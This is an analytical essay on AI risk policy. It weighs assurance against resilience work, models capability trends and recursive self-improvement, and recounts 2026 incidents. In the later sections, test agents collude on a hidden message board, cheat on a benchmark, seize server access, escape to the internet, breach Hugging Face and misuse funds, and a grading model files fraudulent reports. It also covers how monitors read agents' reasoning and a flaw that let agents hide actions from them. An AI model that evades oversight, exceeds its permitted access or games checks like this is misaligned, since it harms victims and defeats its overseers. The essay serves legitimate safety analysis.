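Two of the 23 recommendations are specifically about resilience, though each contains several projects. These projects include using AI to find and patch flaws in open-source software, spending $80 million a year on early detection of pathogens, and stockpiling respirators. The Institute for Progress points out that more resilience could raise the level of risk at which pacing becomes necessary. Six other recommendations would develop technology for checking whether companies and countries keep to agreements about AI, a field in which barely 50 people work worldwide. Seven would help the United States extend its lead over China, which the think tank estimates at about eight months.

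The list contains much less assurance work. One recommendation is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines on unacceptable risk, human oversight and what share of their resources companies should spend on safety, but the Institute for Progress does not ask anyone to commit to following them. If a system crossed one of the risk thresholds, officials would only consider moving resources away from automated research. None of the 23 recommendations would require a company to show that a system was safe before training or using it.

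Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already worried about this kind of gap in *Import AI 405* in March 2025. He listed policies he had supported because they were useful on any timeline. They included independent testing organisations, better government monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. He asked whether they would be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not".

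Clark suggested three stronger measures that people might regret if AI took longer to arrive. AI companies could adopt extreme security, but this would make life miserable for their staff and slow their research. Governments could require independent testing before release, which would also slow development and might provoke a backlash. Campaigners could dramatise specific misuses of AI to get policymakers' attention, but they might lose credibility if nothing happened, or give somebody the idea. Clark did not say which he would choose. Independent testing is a central form of assurance, but a low-regret list tends to exclude measures of this kind.

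Low-regret lists mostly guard against regretting action, but people can also regret inaction. Suppose a measure costs 10 units on any timeline and prevents 100 units of harm if timelines are short, but none otherwise. If the chance of short timelines is 20%, the measure has an average net benefit of 10 units, although there is an 80% chance that people will regret it. Another measure costs 1 unit and brings a benefit of 4 on any timeline, for a net benefit of 3. A low-regret list would include only the second measure, which does less than a third as much good on average.

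People also disagree about which measures are low-regret. The Institute for Progress wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, because a longer American lead would give companies more time to manage risks. Ord thinks that by 2035 existing export controls may have backfired, because they will have given China 13 years of extra reason to build its own chip industry. The institute also recommends making it easier to build data centres, and Clark's list included more chips and electricity. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is the main danger might regret either of these recommendations on any timeline.

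Governments can reduce the burden of the stronger measures by preparing them without yet imposing them. If officials have already written the testing rules and developed the technology to enforce them, they could act much faster once the danger is clear. Such preparation seems to be the best feature of the 23 recommendations, but it works only if somebody notices in time that an agreed threshold has been crossed and has the authority to respond.

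### How the best split changes

A simple model shows how probability, leverage and diminishing returns together affect the balance between assurance and resilience. It assumes that takeoff will be either fast or slow, that assurance helps only if takeoff is fast, and that resilience helps only if takeoff is slow. The last two assumptions aren't quite true, but they make the effects easier to see.

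Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff, and let L be the leverage of assurance in a fast takeoff divided by the leverage of resilience in a slow one. Assurance has a weight of p × L, and resilience a weight of 1 − p. If returns don't diminish, the whole budget should go to whichever has the larger weight. If benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, as Cotton-Barratt suggests, the best split is proportional to the weights. *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* uses a similar model in which benefits grow with the square root of effort. Returns then diminish more slowly, and the best split is proportional to the squares of the weights.

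All the numbers in the table are illustrative. The last three columns show the share of the budget that should go to assurance, with the rest going to resilience.

| Chance of fast takeoff | Relative leverage of assurance (L) | Share for assurance, logarithmic returns | Share for assurance, square-root returns | Share for assurance, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 6% | 0% |
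| 20% | 3 | 43% | 36% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% | Any split |
| 50% | 3 | 75% | 90% | 100% |

If two people agree that a fast takeoff has a 20% chance but disagree about leverage, one might therefore give assurance 20% of the budget and the other 43%. Even people who agree about both probability and leverage might choose different shares, such as 75% and 100%, because they disagree about how quickly returns diminish. Betting everything on one scenario makes sense only if returns barely diminish.

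The split becomes more even if each kind of work helps in both scenarios. In the last row, suppose resilience also has a leverage of 1 in a fast takeoff, perhaps because better computer security makes a takeover harder. With logarithmic returns, the best share for assurance falls from 75% to 60%. If assurance also has a leverage of 1 in a slow takeoff, its share rises to 67%.

Moderate mistakes about the split lose little of the benefit in this model. In the last row with square-root returns, the best share for assurance is 90%, but an even split achieves 89% of the maximum benefit. Spending nothing on assurance achieves only 32%. The loss may also depend on the direction of the mistake. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated that a funder who was almost certain of medium timelines would do 40% more good after switching to a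 plan for short ones. A funder who switched in the opposite direction would do 20% more. These figures rest on Cook's best guesses, but they support Ord's advice to lean towards an early arrival.

Spreading effort works badly when projects are useless until finished. If a vaccine factory and a reliable method for detecting sabotage each need 60% of the budget, an even split pays for neither. The same problem arises if, as MIRI argues, a single failure could be unrecoverable, because assurance that falls short of the necessary standard might then be worth very little. People who accept this argument have reason to fund a few projects fully instead of giving a little to everything.

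The table also describes total effort, including what others are already doing. Suppose the field spends 80 units on assurance and 20 on resilience, and a funder who thinks the best split is even has 10 more to give. The funder should give all 10 to resilience, since it would take 60 to make the split even.

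## How fast and how evenly capabilities are advancing

The best split between assurance and resilience work depends heavily on how likely a fast takeoff is, and current AI progress offers some evidence about that. General capabilities are advancing quickly but steadily, while some specific ones, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks, have advanced in jumps. This difference affects warning time because a single dangerous capability may be enough to cause an unrecoverable failure.

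### The steady index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch earlier estimated the recent pace at about 15 points a year.

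The rise has been very regular, as we would expect if progress were continuous. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Each new record after o1 (December 2024), up to and including Fable 5's, beat the last by at most about 3 points, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate.

A regular trend can still change its slope. Extending the older trend to September 2026 gives a score of about 145, which the new trend reached in April 2025. Someone who used the old trend in September 2024 to plan a two-year project would therefore have had only seven months before scores reached that level. About 5 points of the eventual 20-point error came from a jump when reasoning models appeared, and the rest came from the steeper slope.

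### Jumps in particular abilities

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI system into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the software that connects every company's models to the games in the same way. ARC Prize called this a "step-function change", although Claude Opus 5 had already scored 30% in July.

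Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize used a different harness, which let the model keep its private reasoning between moves. On the Standard harness, its score fell to 17.5% when ARC Prize set it to low effort. How people run a model can therefore matter as much as which model they run, and a developer that tests a model in a plain set-up may badly underestimate it. The games are a limited guide to danger because they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

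The evidence on cyberattacks is more worrying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

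Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its abilities. A later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, so a developer can produce a notable gain without releasing a new model.

AISI doesn't know whether these two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks were eight hours or longer, and it had few timings from human experts for those. It also limited how much text each model could process, which understates what the models can do. The results are strong evidence of a sudden improvement on AISI's tasks, but weaker evidence about attacks on well-defended organisations, because nobody was defending the simulated networks.

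### How a smooth average can hide a jump

GPT-5.5 looked ordinary on the general index when it came out in April 2026. It scored 159, slightly below the 160 that Epoch AI's trend gives for that date, while the more powerful Pro version scored 162. Anyone watching only the index would have had no reason to expect GPT-5.5's cyber results. Astra also looked less remarkable on the index than on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI gave it 167 in September, about 4.5 points above the previous record. The trend was then at 165, and a new record could plausibly have fallen between 162 and 171.

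Imagine an index that averages ten abilities. It rises by 14 points in a year if all ten abilities rise by 14, but also if nine rise by 5 and one rises by 95. Epoch's method is more elaborate than a simple average, but any single score leaves out some differences between abilities. If the ability that rose by 95 points is hacking, the index doesn't show the change that matters most to defenders.

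Results can also jump when the underlying progress is smooth. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Suppose a model has to get every step right and has the same chance of success at each one.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A defender who counted only completed attacks would see almost none for a long time and then many. AISI also records how many steps each model completes, so it can detect progress earlier. Evaluators should therefore be able to predict some apparent jumps in capability by measuring the parts of a dangerous task separately, though they need to know which task to worry about.

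Progress is uneven even across similar tests. OpenAI's own figures, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, show Astra scoring 100% on one test of exploiting software flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% two months earlier. On another, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. In July 2026, before Astra, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game and also described a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Mythos.

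Faster or less even progress can greatly shorten the warning time. Suppose the first recoverable cyber failures occur when AI can do one-hour attacks, and the first unrecoverable ones when it can do 16-hour attacks, four doublings later. If each doubling takes 8 months, the warning time is 32 months, enough for eight rounds of repair at 4 months each. If each takes 4.7 months, it is about 19 months, enough for four rounds. If one new model then brings two of the four doublings at once, just over 9 months remain, enough for two. Neither the faster doubling nor the jump would necessarily show up in the general index.

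### How long adaptation buffers are

Against misuse, defenders also have the adaptation buffer. One measure of it is how far the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the general gap at about four months. More recent scores suggest a similar gap. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was released in July, and its developer had promised to publish the weights at the end of that month. It scored 157 on the index, a score the best closed models had passed in March.

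Other measurements give a somewhat longer buffer. The US government's testing body, CAISI (2026), judged the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

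AISI's range comes from two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The gap may therefore be longer for attacks that require sustained planning, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because AISI has few simulated networks.

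If the gap between open and frontier models stayed at 4 to 7 months, open models would reach the level of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against that inference because its comparison covers progress only up to February, and the later jump at the frontier may be harder to copy. Such a jump could temporarily lengthen the time before open models catch up, while leaving less warning of risks from the frontier models themselves.

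When an open model catches up, attackers gain other advantages besides capability. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with that model, compared with about $85 for the closed models, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or monitor who uses them. A buffer of 4 to 7 months helps defenders only if they can use the best closed models during it, and some slower defenders may not have finished preparing when it ends.

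### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The index might not stay steady if AI begins to accelerate its own development. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a demanding test for recursive self-improvement, in which each system must help produce a successor that can make the next improvement more efficiently, and these gains must continue from one system to the next. A single AI-designed improvement would not meet this test. Progress can also speed up in calendar time without meeting it, for example because many more copies of a system are working at once.

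Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a similar question, which is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. In their model, researchers and AI systems find better algorithms, the algorithms produce more capable AI, and that AI does more research. The loop accelerates if

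r × e × c > 1

Here r measures how much algorithmic progress extra research effort produces, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The term e measures how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, and c measures how much AI capability increases as algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set c at about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to Epoch's index. With these values, the loop accelerates if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

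If each point raises researchers' productivity by 9%, a 7-point gain makes them not quite twice as productive. But if r is 1, tripling efficiency again in the same time would take three times the research effort, so without more people or chips, the next tripling would take longer than the last. If each point raised productivity by just over 15%, a 7-point gain would triple it, and the next tripling of efficiency would take as long as the last.

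The gap between 9% and 15% is less reassuring than it looks, because other researchers estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year rather than threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But the tenfold estimate fits the index poorly, because those gains alone would add about 15 points a year, leaving no contribution from the rapid growth in computing power. If research effort has grown faster than threefold, the threshold would instead be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

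The 9% figure is also a rough estimate, based partly on what engineers say about their own productivity. In a survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gave a figure of about four. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these gains hard to interpret, but think the upward trend is clear. Two of them wrote in a July note published by METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

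In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Both claims can be true, because if AI took over 26% of the work and finished it instantly, while the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work in this way to double the pace. But AI also helps with work that people lead, so the true speed-up could be larger.

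METR's November report concluded that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues either, because AI can speed up research without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. The most important data is redacted, so outsiders can't tell how close the acceleration is to sustaining itself.

### Why an acceleration might stall

AI may be much better at some parts of AI research than others. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of model.

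Because of the same unevenness, progress could accelerate in coding, mathematics and AI research but not in most of the economy. Christiano expected rapid economic growth to reveal a takeoff in progress, but an acceleration limited to those fields would give little such warning. Hacking may also accelerate, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked.

Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, although he found one credible. He thinks much depends on whether AI progress mainly requires many small adjustments, which current models may be able to make, or rare creative ideas, which they haven't yet shown they can produce. He also thinks models make more mistakes than their users notice, which would make AI-led research less valuable than it appears. Even a superintelligence developed in a data centre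 might start out like a brilliant graduate, with no experience of most jobs. Ord guesses that it could take between six months and 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job.

This last argument is a better reason to expect slow economic change than to expect a long warning. An AI system might be able to attack computer networks or design its successor long before it could run a large company. Ord himself thinks even a temporary acceleration could make AI considerably more dangerous.

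### Signs of a fast or slow takeoff

Some future observations would be more informative than another point or two on a general index.

| What to observe | Would suggest a fast takeoff | Would suggest a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained per ECI point | Rises from 9% past about 15% | Stays near 9% or falls |
| Which research AI speeds up | Choosing directions and designing new kinds of model | Mainly coding and easily checked improvements |
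| Progress when computing power grows more slowly | Continues at the same pace or faster | Slows down too |
| Time needed to develop each generation | Keeps getting shorter | Stops falling because training and experiments take time |
| Gains between successive models | Get larger, across many unrelated abilities | Stay small, with jumps confined to a few abilities |

The last row also matters for reasons unrelated to the intelligence explosion. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that larger jumps between releases would prevent society from learning from the harmful effects of intermediate systems. A company that kept several generations of models for internal use would have the same effect, even if its own progress was smooth.

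The measure in the first row would be the most useful, but outsiders can't track it well. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research. They ask companies to publish this figure, along with the computing power used to train recent models and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Benchmark scores are easier to obtain but may miss the relevant change, as the GPT-5.5 case shows.

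Even good data might give little warning of explosive growth. Ord shows that AI progress can approach infinity in his equations only if the time needed to develop each generation shrinks towards zero. In practice, that time would reach some minimum, and growth would then become less explosive. But if the first generation took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the whole sequence would fit into a year. After nine months, observers would have seen only two new generations, the second arriving faster than the first, and a growth spurt that later stalled might look the same at that point.

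## Whether failures are noticed and repaired in time

With less warning, people have to repair failures faster. The incidents of 2026 provide real cases for estimating how long repairs take. The earlier example of escaping AI agents assumed a repair time of 4 months. In the summer of 2026, agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and the company has published most of the relevant dates.

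### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release.

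Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents they investigated were supposed to work separately and offline. By Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and agents took only four hours to develop a way to cheat on the whole test.

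OpenAI's staff were much slower. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal server until it failed. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the server, so they removed that access, rebuilt the server and let testing resume on 7 July.

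The leaders handling that repair did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The repair held for less than two days. The rebuilt server went online early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI to investigate its agents. A day later it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among their files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Until then, the two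 companies had been investigating different parts of the same attack separately.

### How long the repairs took

The table gives the main dates for four failures at OpenAI.

| Failure | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When the public learned | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use the internet without permission | 26 May | Late May | 26 August, in full | Server rebuilt 6 July; agents online again 8 July |
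| An agent spends money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October | Internet access blocked before training resumed on 1 October |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; connection made 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Test blocked 20 July; last copy of the model shut down 29 July; largest training run on hold until 28 August |
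| A research model escapes during training | 20 September | 20 September | 25 September | Training resumed 1 October |

Repair time depends on which failure and which repair are used to measure it. OpenAI blocked the test 9 days after the break-in on 11 July and let its largest planned training run go ahead 48 days after the break-in. But the agents had first reached the internet on 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI blocked the test and 94 days before it let the training run go ahead.

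Even that may be too short, because a repair is complete only when the fix works. Another research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI had let the large run proceed. If the repair was complete only when OpenAI resumed training with stronger protections on 1 October, it took 128 days, or just over four months. That is very close to the figure in the earlier example, though that example required a fix at every developer and this case involves only one company.

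If the length of cyber task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by about 86% in 128 days. The protections OpenAI finished in October therefore have to contain considerably more capable agents than those that first got out in May.

OpenAI responded much faster the second time. After the September escape, it paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The state of California, which is suing the company, says the pause lasted only five days. The figures seem to differ because OpenAI counts from the escape and the state counts from the announcement on 25 September.

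One of the earlier examples left a warning time of just over 9 months after a jump in cyber capability. That is enough for two rounds of correction if each repair takes four months, or about 25 if each takes 11 days. But the 11-day figure comes from a failure that OpenAI noticed immediately, and OpenAI missed many others for months.

### Failures found late or by outsiders

By mid-October, OpenAI had described 19 incidents on a public page. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The payment from the cryptocurrency wallet became public about 16 weeks after it happened. In another case, which OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In both cases the model had questioned in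 its written reasoning whether it should go ahead, so anyone reading that reasoning at the time could have intervened.

Outsiders found some of the failures. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI had known about the posts, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that it then acknowledged it had not made the episode public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company told reporters it had considered the posts similar to behaviour it had already described, and that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

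Later that month, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

The public list of failures is incomplete. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California alleged in November that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of those cases public, about a third. No court has tested the state's allegations, and the count probably mixes serious escapes with trivial ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company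 has identified.

Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. At least three months passed between the earliest breach and its disclosure. METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's own model reports. The list draws mainly on what companies publish, and METR cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

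Estimates of repair time are biased too low because the failures nobody has noticed yet, which have the longest repair times, are missing from the data. An average can also hide the dangerous cases. Suppose a company notices 90% of failures at once and repairs them in 11 days, but takes an extra three months to notice the other 10%. Its average repair time would be about 20 days, which looks comfortable, but it would notice too late to repair any failure in the slow group that becomes unrecoverable within two months.

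Other developers and potential victims cannot begin their own repairs until they hear about a problem. OpenAI began publishing reports under a new, voluntary disclosure framework in September. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events.

### Whether the repairs carried over

The July repair failed quickly because it closed only the route the responders knew about, and the agents found another. This kind of repair has to be repeated for every new weakness. OpenAI has since tried to make more general changes to its software, models and the way its staff respond.

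Both the models and the software around them needed repair. When OpenAI reviewed the experimental model's training, it found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during one training run, and that training had reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. Some of the agents involved in July had been in training while the earlier message board existed. If a failure is not repaired promptly, the next model can therefore learn to repeat it. OpenAI locked away the experimental model and stopped training others derived from it.

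The test made the behaviour more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task rarely gave up. OpenAI can fix this cause fairly easily by removing impossible tasks or rewarding a model for admitting defeat, but it may be harder to foresee which other tasks will prove impossible.

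The most important change for repair time is OpenAI's expanded use of automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting anything worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false, they should pause the activity. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

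In its technical report, OpenAI estimates that the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of failure.

The monitors may also work less well on newer models. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour, Fortune reports. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*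 (2026).

Two pauses gave OpenAI time for this work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the first, in the summer, when the company stopped some training of models intended for release. That stop lasted two weeks, though the largest planned run was delayed longer. During the second pause, before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a modest claim, since a capable agent might be able to exploit a more difficult route.

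The September escape was also much less serious than the July break-in. It resulted from a configuration error, gave the model only limited access and led to a quick halt. If failures keep getting less serious as models get stronger, the repairs are accumulating, as the adaptation cycle requires, but one more case is not enough to establish that trend. On 6 October, five days after training resumed, an AI model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on its findings. The company caught and disclosed this within ten days, but the failure is concerning because AI does much of the checking in this system.

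OpenAI has also become more cautious about releases. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, Inc. Russia described reports of a delay to the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI had not confirmed any link to the incidents. Holding back a model protects its potential users but does less for organisations like Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never planned to release the model that broke in.

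Independent reviewers may become better able to judge the repairs, because OpenAI is giving METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and one other group access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. But Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. METR has asked for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and told The Decoder that these could take weeks or months. A three-month investigation would use up most of a four-month repair time, so developers would often have to act before they knew the cause.

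### What defenders do with early access

Developers can let defenders use their strongest cyber models during the adaptation buffer, which AISI put at 4 to 7 months for cyberattacks. This works only if defenders fix the flaws they find and their users install the fixes.

OpenAI opened a model called GPT-6 Cyber to selected security customers after it had found 81 new flaws in the Firefox web browser, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. This is evidence that AI can greatly speed up the search for flaws. It doesn't show how many of the 81 Firefox's developers have fixed, which determines whether anyone is safer. A team that could fix and release 20 a month would need about four months to deal with them all, which is the shorter end of the buffer. If the model found another 81 in the meantime, the team would still be four months behind.

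A flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, shows how the later steps can take longer than the search. OpenAI's agents found it while testing the company's defences during the September pause. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anybody knew that it created a security risk. They did not release a new version with the correction until OpenAI told them about the danger, at least seven months later. Everyone who runs software that includes Brotli, such as the popular web tools Node.js and Envoy, then had to install the update.

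Defenders could shorten this delay without better AI by releasing and installing updates more often. The obvious way for AI companies to measure an early-access programme is by the proportion of flaws that have been fixed on users' systems by the time comparable open models appear. The number of flaws found can rise quickly even if this proportion barely changes.

### Plans for responding together

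AI companies' safety policies give less attention to responding to failures than to preventing them. In March 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argued that these policies concentrate on testing models, restricting their use and deciding when to release them. They set out what a company will do when its own model becomes too dangerous, but have much less on how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if a model caused harm anyway.

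Mengesha thinks companies have good commercial reasons to leave this out. Most of the benefit would go to others, as with other resilience work. A company that publishes exactly what it would do in a crisis also gives up room to negotiate with regulators and rivals. If it sets its threshold too low, repeated false alarms will create pressure to weaken the plan.

Other dangerous industries have dealt with parts of this problem. International health rules require countries to report outbreaks within fixed times. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so that people do not have to argue during an emergency about what "serious" means. These arrangements developed over decades, often after disasters, and Mengesha doubts that there will be as much time to learn from experience with AI.

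He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. Each organisation would then file a plan stating what evidence would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and exercises and real incidents would help improve the plans. To encourage honest plans, the authority could favour companies with good plans in public contracts, or require a financial bond that a company would lose if it failed to act as promised.

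In the Hugging Face attack, an agreed way to share evidence might have let the two companies make the connection on 16 or 17 July instead of 20 July, saving three or four of the 55 days between the first unauthorised internet access and containment. Most of the delay arose inside OpenAI, where the people who noticed the message board in May and the leaders who handled the July incident did not have the same information. A realistic exercise might have revealed this problem, but filing a plan alone would not have solved it.

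Coordination could make a bigger difference for the other victims. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, in some cases months after it happened. A rule like the one for disease outbreaks would require a developer to notify anyone affected within a few days of finding out, so that they could start their own repairs sooner. It would not help with failures the developer has not yet noticed.

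Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for dangers that could destroy humanity. But he argues that additional effort would do the most good in coordination, because so little has gone into it. That is plausible, but he has not measured the effect of a registry, and a registry needs cooperation from companies that have reasons to resist it.

### Two readings of 2026

The incidents can support the case for resilience work. They happened while the agents could still be stopped, Hugging Face itself ended the attack within days, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", delayed training and changed how it monitors its models. Its next serious failure was smaller, and it responded in days. People who expect gradual progress hope that learning from failure will work roughly this way.

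These events can also support the case for assurance. OpenAI's staff saw the danger in May and did not stop it, their first repair failed within two days, and outsiders discovered important parts of what had happened. In its complaint against the company, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The agents' victims had to deal with some of the consequences. California says Hugging Face's security team had to spend two weeks repairing the damage.

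The record seems to support the second reading on detection and the first on the response after detection. OpenAI acted within hours or days once it understood that it had a serious problem, but it took eight weeks to understand this in the worst documented case and longer in several less serious ones. Better monitoring should therefore shorten repair time more than faster patching would, and it would also give developers better evidence about whether a model is safe to release.

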